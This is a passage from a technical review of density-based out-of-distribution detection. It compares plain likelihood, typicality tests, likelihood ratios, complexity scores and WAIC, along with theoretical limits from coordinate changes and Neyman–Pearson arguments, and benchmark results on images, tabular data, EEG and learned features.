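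The underlying scores support the conclusion even without the criterion. Likelihood had the highest average AUROC, at 0.858 against 0.836 for the runner-up, and no method beat it by more than 0.166 on any data set. It also did better overall than the typicality test. Likelihood did worse than chance on only one of the 47 data sets, Yeast, where eight of the 13 other methods also did worse than chance. Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings by its average score on these same data sets, which requires labelled anomalies that someone building a gate may not have.

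They attribute the difference from images to tabular data having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between features. If each independent feature gives the unfamiliar data a similar entropy advantage, the total advantage grows with the number of features. Weaker correlations also give a flow less to exploit. CIFAR-10 has an estimated intrinsic dimension of 11, which is 0.4% of its 3,072 pixel values. For four of the tabular sets, the estimate is between 39% and 81% of the number of features.

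Their own experiment suggests that these two factors aren't enough to explain the inversion. They reduced images to 30 roughly independent components and trained a flow on those, which left it few dimensions and little correlation to model. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC on SVHN rose only from 0.231 with 1,024 components to 0.314 with 30, still far below chance. A likely reason is that house numbers still varied less than photographs in those components, just as the unfamiliar data did in the one-dimensional example.

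Plain likelihood is therefore a reasonable first choice for an agent that observes a few varied state variables, and corrections designed for images may not help. Data from hundreds of closely related sensors is more like image data, and Kim and colleagues exclude comparable data, such as raw gene measurements, from their claim.

Whether a likelihood gate works also depends on the type of fault. A temperature sensor that sticks near its usual reading produces data with almost no entropy in the middle of the familiar range, so a likelihood gate lets every reading through. A typicality test over many readings could catch it. Suppose normal readings vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 and the sensor sticks 0.4 above the mean. The squared deviations of 100 normal readings add up to about 100, give or take 14, but those of 100 stuck readings add up to only 16.

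## What a density can say about novelty in principle

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even a model whose density exactly matches that of the familiar data gives no fixed ranking of inputs from familiar to unfamiliar. The ranking depends on the coordinates used to record the inputs, and those can change without changing what the inputs represent.

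### Changing the coordinates

Saving a photograph in another format doesn't make the scene any less familiar. Le Lan and Dinh turn this into a principle: given unlimited data and a perfect model, a novelty detector should reach the same verdict after any continuous, invertible change of coordinates $f$. Densities break the principle, because

$$p_Z(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

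Where $f$ spreads inputs apart, their density falls, and where it squeezes them together, their density rises.

The simplest case has one dimension. Let $F(x)$ be the cumulative distribution, the share of familiar inputs below $x$, and record each input as $z=F(x)$. The derivative of $F$ is $p$, so

$$p_Z(z)=\frac{p_X(x)}{F'(x)}=1$$

for every input. Under a standard bell curve, $x=0$ has 90 times the density of $x=3$. In the new coordinates these points are $z=0.5$ and $z=0.99865$, and both have density 1. No information has gone missing, since anyone can recover $x$ from $z$, but the density no longer separates the two points. The same construction works in many dimensions if each value is replaced by its cumulative probability given the values before it.

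Le Lan and Dinh also prove that a suitable change to a single coordinate can give the inputs almost any densities, including ones that reverse the original ranking. The problem remains even when the final distribution is fixed in advance, as a flow's Gaussian noise is. In two or more dimensions, for any two inputs, there is a continuous invertible map that swaps their densities but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The map rotates a small region by half a turn, with the rotation fading to zero at the region's edge. Two perfect flows could therefore place the same image at different distances from the centre of the noise, so tests on noise vectors are vulnerable too.

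These maps are artificial, but cameras routinely apply milder ones. Many image formats store roughly $v=u^{1/2.2}$, where $u$ is the light intensity on a scale from 0 to 1. By the formula above, switching from intensities to stored values multiplies the density by $2.2\,v^{1.2}$ for each value. This raises the log-density of an image with stored values around 0.8 by $1.2\log_2 4=2.4$ bits per dimension more than that of an image with values around 0.2. The gap between house numbers and photographs in the original Glow experiment was only about 1.1 bits per dimension.

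Le Lan and Dinh's example uses 15,625 single pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, spread evenly over a cube of colour values ten units wide. About one in 1,000 is white, within a cube one unit wide, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The white cube has a thousandth of the black cube's volume, so the two colours have the same density. A density threshold therefore flags only the grey pixels, although most people would pick the white ones as the anomalies.

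The argument applies directly only to continuous inputs. PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to 8-bit pixel values, and relabelling those values doesn't change their probabilities. But the probabilities still depend on how someone chose to divide brightness into 256 levels, or text into tokens.

### The four corrections in new coordinates

Let $J(x)$ be the logarithm of the determinant's absolute value. The log-density at each $x$ drops by $J(x)$, and the entropy $\mathbb{H}$ rises by the average of $J$ over familiar data.

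| Score | In the new coordinates | Ranking of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | $\log p(x)-J(x)$ | Can change |
| Likelihood ratio | $\log p(x)-\log r(x)$ | Stays the same |
| WAIC | $\mathrm{WAIC}(x)-J(x)$ | Can change |
| Typicality | $\lvert-\log p(x)+J(x)-\mathbb{H}-\mathbb{E}[J]\rvert$ | Can change |
| Complexity score | Depends on the compressor | Depends on the compressor |

Le Lan and Dinh give the results for plain likelihood, typicality and the ratio. The other two rows follow from the same formula but are not in their paper.

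A change of coordinates alters both densities in a ratio by the same $J(x)$ term, so the term cancels. This holds when both densities are transformed with the change-of-variables formula, but not necessarily when two networks are retrained on the transformed data. The ratio can still be inaccurate, since a bad background model produces the same bad ranking in all coordinates.

In WAIC, $J(x)$ is the same for every model in the ensemble, so it shifts the mean but not the variance. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's disagreement score leaves out the mean, so it doesn't change. This invariance is an argument for their score that doesn't depend on any benchmark.

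An input's typicality is sure to stay the same only when $J$ is constant, as when someone rescales all pixel values by the same factor. The cumulative map gives every input exactly the average log-density, so every input passes the typicality test.

The complexity score stays the same under a change of coordinates if the compressor's file lengths are converted into a probability distribution and transformed along with the model, because the score is then a ratio. Compressing the transformed file instead can change the score completely. After the cumulative map, familiar images look like uniform noise, which no compressor can shrink, while unfamiliar images may keep some structure. Even rescaling matters if the threshold is zero. Dividing pixel values by 256 adds 8 bits per dimension to every log-likelihood and lowers every score by the same amount, so almost any image is accepted as familiar.

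### The best test needs a second density

In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which test is best when both distributions are known. Let $q$ be the density of the unfamiliar data. Among all tests with a given false-alarm rate, the one that flags an input when $q(x)/p(x)$ exceeds a threshold has the highest detection rate. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, add that this ratio also gives the highest AUROC, and that Bayes' rule leads to the same place. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is unfamiliar, then

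$$P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid x)=\frac{\alpha\,q(x)}{\alpha\,q(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p(x)},$$

which rises with $q(x)/p(x)$.

Thresholding $p$ alone is the special case in which $q$ is constant, because the ratio is then high exactly where $p$ is low. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, observed that most work in the field relied on this assumption without stating it. Zhang and Wischik trace it to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, and a proof of optimality in a later study of latent diffusion models depends on it. For images, samples from a uniform $q$ are random noise, the only kind of input in the running example that plain likelihood caught every time. The choice of $q$ also helps explain the coordinate problem. A distribution that is uniform over stored pixel values is not uniform over light intensities, so changing coordinates amounts to changing the guess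 about $q$.

The table shows how much the guess matters in a simple case, where the familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each column gives the detection rates of the best rule for one kind of unfamiliar data, set to a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Unfamiliar data | Flag beyond ±1.96 | Flag within ±0.063 | Flag above 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | 80% | 0.6% | 42% |
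| Mean 0, deviation 0.1 | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Mean 2, deviation 1 | 52% | 0.7% | 64% |

The first column is plain likelihood. The middle row is the kind of case Zhang and Wischik use to argue that the likelihood paradox is ordinary statistics and can occur without a deep network. In that row, the best rule flags the *most* probable inputs.

Zhang and Wischik interpret most of the corrections as different guesses at $q$: copies of the training data corrupted by noise, a large collection of general images, a model with limited context, or a file compressor. They conclude that the ratio is a principled method rather than a patch for a broken one. Their account also covers detectors that use the entropy $H$ of a classifier's predictions, which correspond to $q(x)\propto e^{H(x)}p(x)$, though they don't know what data from that distribution would look like.

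That last example suggests the reading is too permissive, because almost any novelty score $s(x)$ is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio for $q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{s(x)}$, as long as this has a finite integral. Being a likelihood ratio therefore counts in a score's favor only if the implied $q$ is believable. For the single-input typicality score, $q$ is flat wherever $p$ is below its typical level and proportional to $p^2$ wherever it is above. Using that score in effect assumes that novel inputs will be either noise or a concentrated version of the most probable familiar inputs. Faces are neither of these to a CIFAR-10 model, and the two-tailed score did badly on them.

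Scott and Blanchard offer a way to estimate the right ratio without guessing. Suppose that a robot's owner keeps an unlabelled log of what the camera sees in use, and that an unknown share $\pi$ of it is unfamiliar. The density of the log is $h=(1-\pi)p+\pi q$, so

$$\frac{h(x)}{p(x)}=(1-\pi)+\pi\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The left side rises whenever $q/p$ does, so the best test for telling the log from the training data is also the best test for novelty. It requires neither labels nor knowledge of $\pi$. The error bound grows in proportion to $1/\pi$, however, and with $\pi=0$ the detector may be arbitrarily poor. Scott and Blanchard therefore add a few uniformly distributed points to the log, which brings back the old assumption that novelties are uniform, but only when there is nothing better to use. Their guarantee also covers only novelties like those already in the log, while a gate is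 partly meant to catch kinds that have not appeared before, such as the first frosted lens.

### No test works for every kind of novelty

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that detecting novelty requires some guess about what the novel data look like. Unless a score practically identifies the input, there are other distributions under which its values are distributed exactly as they are under the familiar data. This holds even if the score uses the exact density of the familiar data. On those distributions, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the AUROC is 0.5.

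The proof rearranges inputs that share a score. In its example, familiar points follow a round two-dimensional Gaussian, whose density depends only on distance from the centre. Moving every point onto a diagonal line through the centre, while keeping its distance from the centre, produces data that look nothing like the original cloud but have the same distribution of log-density. The typicality score also fails, since it is computed from the same log-density. The upside-down photographs that neither a single Glow nor WAIC could detect are close to a natural example.

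*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites more recent theorems with a similar conclusion. Without assumptions about the distributions, no learning method can be guaranteed to approach the best possible detector, however much data it gets.

These results show that a claim to detect novelty in general, without specifying the kind, can't be right. Detection may still work in practice, because the distributions in the proofs are built to defeat a particular score.

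### Model error or typicality

Nalisnick and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both start from the typicality account, in which images of house numbers can have high density even under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs but occupy too little volume to appear in samples from it. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think this explanation is wrong and attribute the high densities to flaws in the models.

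Their main argument is about support, the set of inputs that a distribution can produce. If house numbers had positive density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, they say, an endless supply of those photographs would eventually include some, which they find hard to believe. If the true density is zero, a perfect model separates the two sets without error using likelihood alone. A change of coordinates doesn't affect this, because zero density stays zero.

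They admit that the assumption can't be tested. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere. It's hard to see what could settle this, since we know the CIFAR-10 distribution only through 60,000 photographs. For a gate, the assumption of separate supports is most doubtful for novel images that closely resemble the training images, because a camera in a dry warehouse could conceivably have produced a slightly blurred or frosted image.

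Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also object that overlapping supports would make perfect detection impossible. This objection is weak, because the unavoidable error could be far too small to notice. Their more interesting objection is that, with overlap, a wrong model can detect novelty better than the right one. This is because, by the Neyman–Pearson result, the ideal density to threshold is proportional to $p/q$, which is generally not $p$.

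They showed this by treating a published Glow as the truth. They drew 40,000 images from it, trained a smaller Glow on them for only 50 epochs, and tested both models on celebrity faces. The smaller model fitted the familiar images worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but detected the faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96 for the true density. They think such consequences are a reason to doubt the overlap. One could just as well conclude that fitting the familiar data and detecting novelty are different tasks.

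Their last objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set of long runs leaves out the run of all heads. Replacing one run that has 75% heads with the all-heads run gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher probability. High probability in a small set therefore can't be the reason for calling all heads strange. A defender of the typical set would need another reason, perhaps that all heads is far simpler than the run it replaced, which is an argument about complexity.

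Their alternative to typicality is a small error in the model. Suppose there are one million equally probable familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones with true probability zero. A model that moves 1% of its probability to the unfamiliar images makes each of them slightly more probable than a familiar one. Its average negative log-likelihood on familiar images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8256 nats, and 99 out of 100 generated images are still familiar. With 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% is enough, and the average rises only to 13.8156 nats. The error would not show up in held-out likelihood or generated samples.

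To show that better solutions exist, they trained PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST and lower that of MNIST, much as Kirichenko and colleagues had done with a flow on other image sets. The AUROC on MNIST rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of FashionMNIST fell only from −1550 to −1562. As with the flow, this doesn't show that the network would assign low likelihood to other kinds of unfamiliar images.

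On their view, a typicality test can still be useful. If models are known to assign too much density to some unfamiliar images, flagging suspiciously high values corrects for that error, whether or not the typical-set explanation is right.

### The 2025 critique

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, mainly criticize detectors built on classifiers, but they extend the criticism to generative models. A density measures how probable an input is among familiar data, but detection requires the probability that the input came from somewhere else. In general, $p(x)$ alone doesn't determine that probability.

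In their one-dimensional example, the familiar data have mean 0, the unfamiliar data have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. The model is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1. It fits the familiar data perfectly at $\mu=0$, but detection is best as $\mu$ goes to minus infinity, where the fit is infinitely bad. The AUROC works out to 0.855 at $\mu=0$, 0.919 at $\mu=-1$ and 0.921 in the limit.

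A model centred far to the left ranks inputs by how far right they lie, so the limit is the Neyman–Pearson test for this pair. The model's error improves detection because it is in a helpful direction, and finding that direction requires knowing where the unfamiliar data are. With $\mu=1$ the AUROC drops to 0.5. If the unfamiliar data are equally likely to centre on 2 or −2, the model at −1 averages only 0.710, and thresholding the perfect density is the best possible test. The example therefore shows that a better density does not always detect better, but it gives no reason to prefer a worse model when the direction is unknown.

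Their experiments suggest that the conflict also occurs outside toy cases. They fitted a Gaussian to each class of ResNet-50 features from ImageNet photographs, using the measured covariance. They then moved the covariance step by step towards the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. The likelihood of familiar images fell, and detection of ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes, improved at every step. A possible reason is that the measured covariance gives great weight to directions in which familiar features barely vary, while new classes may differ in other directions.

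RealNVP flows of several sizes trained on CelebA first got better at detecting CIFAR-10 images as their likelihood improved, then got worse. A diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet detected nature photographs from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on a set of textures. It could reconstruct these textures accurately from noisy versions even though it had never trained on them.

Li and colleagues don't think typicality tests avoid the need to decide which summary of a point matters. The usual test checks whether a point lies at the right distance from the centre of a Gaussian, but one could equally check whether the average of its coordinates is near zero. The centre fails the distance test but passes the average test. A point with all 3,072 coordinates equal to 1 lies at exactly the right distance, but its average is about 55 standard deviations too high.

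The same goes for the level of detail. Suppose that half the familiar images are dogs, split equally among 1,000 breeds, and half are cats, split equally among ten. A model that learns the frequency of each breed assigns a typical dog one-hundredth the probability of a typical cat, but this difference doesn't help detect that a horse is novel.

Defenders of density methods can accept much of this. Zhang and Wischik conceded in 2022 that $p(x)$ is unsuitable for comparing two distributions, and they recommend the same ratio that Li and colleagues want, $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$. The generative experiments in the 2025 paper score images by likelihood or by diffusion loss, so they don't test the ratio or the complexity score. Zhang and Wischik also defend $p(x)$ for finding outliers, meaning rare inputs wherever they come from. That is close to Bishop's original purpose. A gate might reasonably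 stop a robot in a familiar but very rare situation, because its network had few training examples of it.

Researchers still dispute whether anyone can supply a $q$ that works on new kinds of input. Zhang and Wischik call this an open question. They suspect that real outside images work better than damaged copies of familiar ones because the outside images have more in common with the test sets. Li and colleagues tried a related idea with a classifier that had an extra class for unfamiliar images. They used keyboards and porcupines as the familiar classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unfamiliar. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

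## Comparisons on common tests and the move to learned features

If each correction depends on a guess about what unfamiliar data look like, each should work on some kinds of data and fail on others. In *Resultant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested three of the four corrections on the same ten pairs of image sets with the same kind of model. The table combines their results with those of the earlier studies and gives the lowest and highest AUROC for single images.

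| Familiar / unfamiliar data | Likelihood ratio | Typicality | Complexity score | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN (much simpler) | 0.17–0.97 | 0.46–0.83 | 0.76–0.97 | 0.15–1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA (about as complex) | 0.70–0.95 | 0.41–0.77 | 0.51–0.86 | 0.34–1.00 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 (much more complex) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.08–0.99 | 0.29–0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 (other objects, same style) | 0.53–0.67 | 0.54–0.57 | 0.54–0.76 | no result |

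The complexity score is the most dependable on house numbers, but it can fail badly when the familiar images are simpler than the new ones. WAIC has both succeeded and failed in every row where anyone tested it. All the corrections are weak in the last row, which is the test most like a robot meeting a new kind of object.

### When a correction improves on plain likelihood

Li and colleagues object that researchers judge new scores mainly on pairs where plain likelihood fails. On pairs where it already works, a new score may do worse. To compare the two, they take a score $S$ that should be high for familiar inputs and measure how far apart its averages are on familiar data $P$ and unfamiliar data $Q$. They then subtract the same gap for the log-likelihood:

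$$A(S)=\big(\mathbb{E}_P[S]-\mathbb{E}_Q[S]\big)-\big(\mathbb{E}_P[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p]\big).$$

A positive $A$ counts as an improvement. For most scores the log-likelihood cancels and leaves a simple condition. The paper doesn't cover typicality, but the same calculation gives the last row of the table, where $h(x)$ is the log-likelihood of $x$ minus the average log-likelihood of familiar data.

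| Score | Condition for $A>0$ | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to a background model $r$ | $\mathbb{E}_Q[\log r]>\mathbb{E}_P[\log r]$ | The background model favours the unfamiliar data |
| Complexity score | $\mathbb{E}_P[L]>\mathbb{E}_Q[L]$ | Familiar data are more complex on average |
| WAIC, large ensemble | $\mathbb{E}_Q[\mathrm{Var}_\theta]>\mathbb{E}_P[\mathrm{Var}_\theta]$ | The models disagree more about unfamiliar data |
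| Typicality | $\mathbb{E}_Q[\max(h,0)]>\mathbb{E}_P[\max(h,0)]$ | Unfamiliar data rise further above the familiar average |

Likelihood ratios, complexity adjustment and typicality tests tend to work when the unfamiliar images are simple. These corrections should therefore help a novelty gate trained on busy scenes, but they may hurt one trained on plain scenes.

However, $A$ compares averages and is a poor measure of how well a score ranks inputs. Doubling the log-likelihood makes $A$ positive whenever plain likelihood has the averages in the right order, without changing how inputs are ranked. A negative $A$ can also be harmless. If the unfamiliar data are more complex, the complexity score reverses the order of the two averages only if the difference in complexity exceeds the difference in log-likelihood.

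The experiments used a variational autoencoder and compressed images with PNG. The table shows AUROCs for eight of the ten pairs.

| Familiar / unfamiliar data | Plain likelihood | Ratio | Complexity | WAIC | Resultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.249 | 0.298 | 0.757 | 0.943 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.077 | 0.246 | 0.732 | 0.659 | 0.883 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.235 | 0.961 | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.992 |
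| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.678 | 0.759 | 0.455 | 0.756 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.993 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| MNIST / FashionMNIST | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.572 | 0.703 | 0.507 | 0.545 | 0.712 |
| CIFAR-100 / CelebA | 0.582 | 0.647 | 0.499 | 0.528 | 0.748 |

The complexity condition fails when SVHN or MNIST is the familiar set, because those images are simpler than the unfamiliar ones. The complexity score still reached 0.993 and 0.990. Serrà and colleagues' score also detected random noise perfectly, even though noise is more complex than any photograph. In these cases the likelihood gap was evidently large enough to remain after complexity was subtracted. With normalizing flows, the gap was sometimes too small. Osada and colleagues measured 0.081 on SVHN against CIFAR-10, and Kim and Yoon measured 0.341 on MNIST against FashionMNIST.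 The condition can therefore show that a loss is possible, but not whether the score will drop by 0.006 or collapse.

Faces are a closer test because they are about as complex as CIFAR-10 photographs. The complexity score helped a lot when faces were the familiar data but hurt when CIFAR-10 was. Both results would fit the condition if the faces in this study were slightly more complex than the photographs. In Serrà and colleagues' data, the faces were slightly simpler, and the score helped when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data. Whether the correction helps may depend on how researchers crop and shrink the faces.

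The ratio barely improved results on house numbers (SVHN), which agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that it works poorly with autoencoders. But it never scored more than 0.02 below plain likelihood on the ten pairs. WAIC did surprisingly well, scoring 0.943 on SVHN, where several other groups had failed to get good results, and 0.969 with SVHN as the familiar set, where Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's autoencoders had scored 0.293. The original WAIC result is therefore not entirely isolated, though success still seems to depend on training details that nobody has identified.

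#### The combined detector

Li and colleagues' own detector, Resultant, changes the autoencoder's likelihood in two ways. The usual likelihood includes a penalty for image codes that are improbable under a standard Gaussian. Resultant replaces that Gaussian, after training, with a distribution fitted to the codes of the training images. It then adds a scaled complexity term,

$$C(x)=\begin{cases} n/n_0 & \text{if } n<n_0,\\ 2-n/n_0 & \text{if } n\ge n_0,\end{cases}$$

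where $n$ is the number of components needed to reproduce the image to a set accuracy and $n_0$ is a reference value for familiar images. The term peaks at $n_0$, so it penalises images that are unusually simple and images that are unusually complex.

Resultant matched or beat plain likelihood on all ten pairs. The paper presents this as a consequence of the design, but the argument holds only if $C$ is higher on average for familiar data. If the unfamiliar images all have complexity $n_0$, they get the highest possible $C$, while familiar images whose complexities are spread around $n_0$ get lower values. The typicality test has the same weakness, but with likelihood instead of complexity.

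With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, Resultant raised the AUROC from almost 0 to 0.801 on single-colour images and from 0.718 to 0.993 on random noise. On traffic signs it reached only 0.530.

### Brain recordings

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) moved the comparison from images to electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Bomatter and Gouk used hospital recordings from two collections with more than 1,000 patients each, cut into two-second segments with 19 channels. They trained a continuous flow as the generative model on unaltered segments. They then created unfamiliar data by altering test segments to mimic accidents that could happen in a clinic, such as plugging electrodes into the wrong sockets or applying the wrong filter.

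The table gives AUROCs for the larger collection. DoSE (density of states) and SITN (Signal in the Noise) are the methods described under typical-set tests. The method in the last column measures how far a segment lies from the familiar classes in the features of a classifier trained to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones. It doesn't use the generative model.

| Alteration | Plain likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN | Distance in classifier features |
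|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 | 0.654 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz weakened | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 | 0.541 |
| Frequencies above 30 Hz weakened | 0.246 | 0.649 | 0.644 | 0.986 | 0.506 |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz weakened | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 | 0.285 |
| Frequencies below 2 Hz weakened | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.604 | 0.348 |
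| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 | 0.775 |
| Different reference electrode | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.851 |

The first three alterations make the signal look smoother to the model, and plain likelihood ranked most of these smoothed segments as more familiar than the originals. Among the unaltered segments, completely flat ones had the highest likelihood and those with violent artefacts had the lowest. So the likelihood paradox is not limited to images. More training data made plain likelihood worse at detecting the segments sampled at 200 Hz.

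Typicality corrects the smoothed cases but does worse than plain likelihood on shuffled channels and on the new reference. Those changes lower the likelihood, so a one-sided threshold detects them better. SITN ranked first on every alteration in this collection. In the second collection, DoSE beat it in six of 15 settings, including two with shuffled channels that the paper's text does not mention. The researchers who ran these comparisons also helped to develop SITN, so an independent comparison would be useful. Four detectors that use the classifier's outputs mostly performed near chance.

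The benchmark leaves out the likelihood ratio, the complexity score and WAIC. Smoothed signals should compress well, so subtracting complexity would probably help with the first three alterations, but the study doesn't test this.

Bomatter and Gouk also measured how much detection improved the classifier's accuracy. The classifier was right on 80.5% of unaltered segments. When they mixed in a resampled copy of every segment, its accuracy fell to 67.5%. Rejecting segments with SITN, at a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, brought accuracy on the rest back to 80.7%. SITN rejected 1.5% of the unaltered segments and let through about one in 200 of the resampled ones. Rejecting segments on which the classifier had low confidence gave an accuracy of 69.3%. But on unaltered data, confidence predicted mistakes better than SITN did, since some familiar recordings are hard to classify.

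### Fitting the density to learned features

All four corrections use the density of the raw input and change how the novelty score is computed from it. Another approach uses plain likelihood as the score but models learned features instead of the raw input. An encoder, usually a network already trained on a large image collection, turns each image into a vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, and the density model learns the distribution of those vectors. If the likelihood of pixels depends mostly on smooth patches and local textures, features that respond to objects should reduce the problem.

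#### The case for plain likelihood

In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove that plain likelihood has the highest possible AUROC if unfamiliar data are uniformly distributed, because the Neyman–Pearson ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ then depends only on $p(x)$.

Uniformity is enough to make likelihood optimal, but likelihood is also optimal whenever $q/p$ falls as $p$ rises. If the familiar data follow a Gaussian, this holds when $q$ is any wider Gaussian with the same centre and shape.

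Järve and colleagues conjecture that some change of coordinates always makes the unfamiliar data uniform. With one-dimensional data, replacing each $x$ by the share of *unfamiliar* inputs below it does this. The familiar density in the new coordinates is $p(x)/q(x)$, so thresholding it is the best test. But constructing these coordinates requires knowing $q$. An encoder can have the same effect only if its features happen to spread the relevant novelties evenly.

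#### Diffusion models on classifier features

To test the idea, Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on features from ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier. They used OpenOOD, a public benchmark that divides unfamiliar datasets into "near" ones, such as photographs of other objects, and "far" ones, such as digits or textures. The noise term in the table is the part of the log-likelihood that measures how probable the final noise vector is. The Gaussian ignores correlations between features. The last column gives the best result from six other detectors that used the same network.

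| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Diffusion likelihood | Noise term only | Gaussian | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.873 | 0.894 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.754 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.705 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.672 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.522 | 0.591 | 0.709 | 0.837 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.638 | 0.711 | 0.772 | 0.939 |

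With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the diffusion likelihood scored 0.933 on SVHN and 0.865 on CIFAR-100. Serrà and colleagues' PixelCNN++, working on pixels, had scored 0.083 and 0.526 on the same pairs, and none of the pixel-based corrections in the first table scored above 0.76 on CIFAR-100. Switching from pixels to learned features improved scores on closely related photographs more than any of those corrections had.

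The results on ImageNet-200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes, are poor. The diffusion model trained for almost 19 hours on a graphics processor and did worse than a Gaussian that took under a minute to fit on a laptop processor. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small for 200 classes. They conclude that feature densities are comparable to the best detectors, but their results support this only for the two CIFAR sets. ResNet-18 learned its features from class labels, so the whole method needs more than unlabelled normal data.

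#### Eleven encoders

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, applied a diffusion model to the feature vectors from eleven encoders. They tested nine of these encoders with ImageNet-1K, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, as the familiar data and four other datasets as the unfamiliar data. The table compares the average AUROC of the diffusion likelihood with that of the better of two other methods that also use no class labels. One measures a vector's distance to nearby training vectors, and the other measures how much of the vector lies outside the main directions of the training features.

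| Encoder | Training of the encoder | Diffusion likelihood | Better rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Class labels | 0.952 | 0.929 |
| Swin | Class labels | 0.916 | 0.929 |
| DeiT | Class labels | 0.829 | 0.855 |
| ResNet50d | Class labels | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| RepVGG | Class labels | 0.820 | 0.878 |
| BiT | Class labels | 0.817 | 0.852 |
| DINOv2 | No labels | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| DINO | No labels | 0.872 | 0.900 |
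| MAE | No labels | 0.638 | 0.666 |

Likelihood clearly beats its rivals when the encoder is ViT, a transformer, ties when it is DINOv2, and loses with the other seven encoders. The paper reports a lead of 4.11 percentage points for ViT, but that is the lead over a variant of the second rival on one of the four unfamiliar sets. A version of the diffusion model that also used class labels averaged 0.964 with ViT, narrowly ahead of the best rival that used labels, at 0.962. It also fell behind with the other supervised encoders.

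Ding and colleagues suggest that the convolutional encoders did badly because their vectors have more dimensions, which makes the density harder to learn. High dimensionality could also explain part of Järve and colleagues' failure on ImageNet-200, although ResNet-18's vectors have fairly few dimensions. The supervised encoders had trained on ImageNet-21K, which includes many categories outside the familiar 1,000, so they may already have learnt to recognise some of the supposedly novel objects.

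The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of score, most clearly in a medical test. The familiar images showed tissue without tumours, and the detector had to flag tissue with tumours. The diffusion likelihood scored 0.894 with an encoder trained on pathology images, but 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs. The two competing methods scored within about 0.01 of it with each encoder.

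When Ding and colleagues varied the diffusion model on DINOv2 features, the models with a better density fit also detected novelty better. Just and Ghosal had found the opposite with flows on pixels. If the new pattern holds elsewhere, someone building a gate could choose a density model solely by how well it fits familiar data.

#### Larger encoders

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, asked whether a complicated density model is needed at all once the encoder is good enough. They compared two detectors on 59 combinations of encoder and task, covering images and text. One fits a single Gaussian to all the familiar feature vectors and measures the distance from its centre, allowing for correlations. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the vectors and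 computes

$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}\,(\nabla_z s(z))},$$

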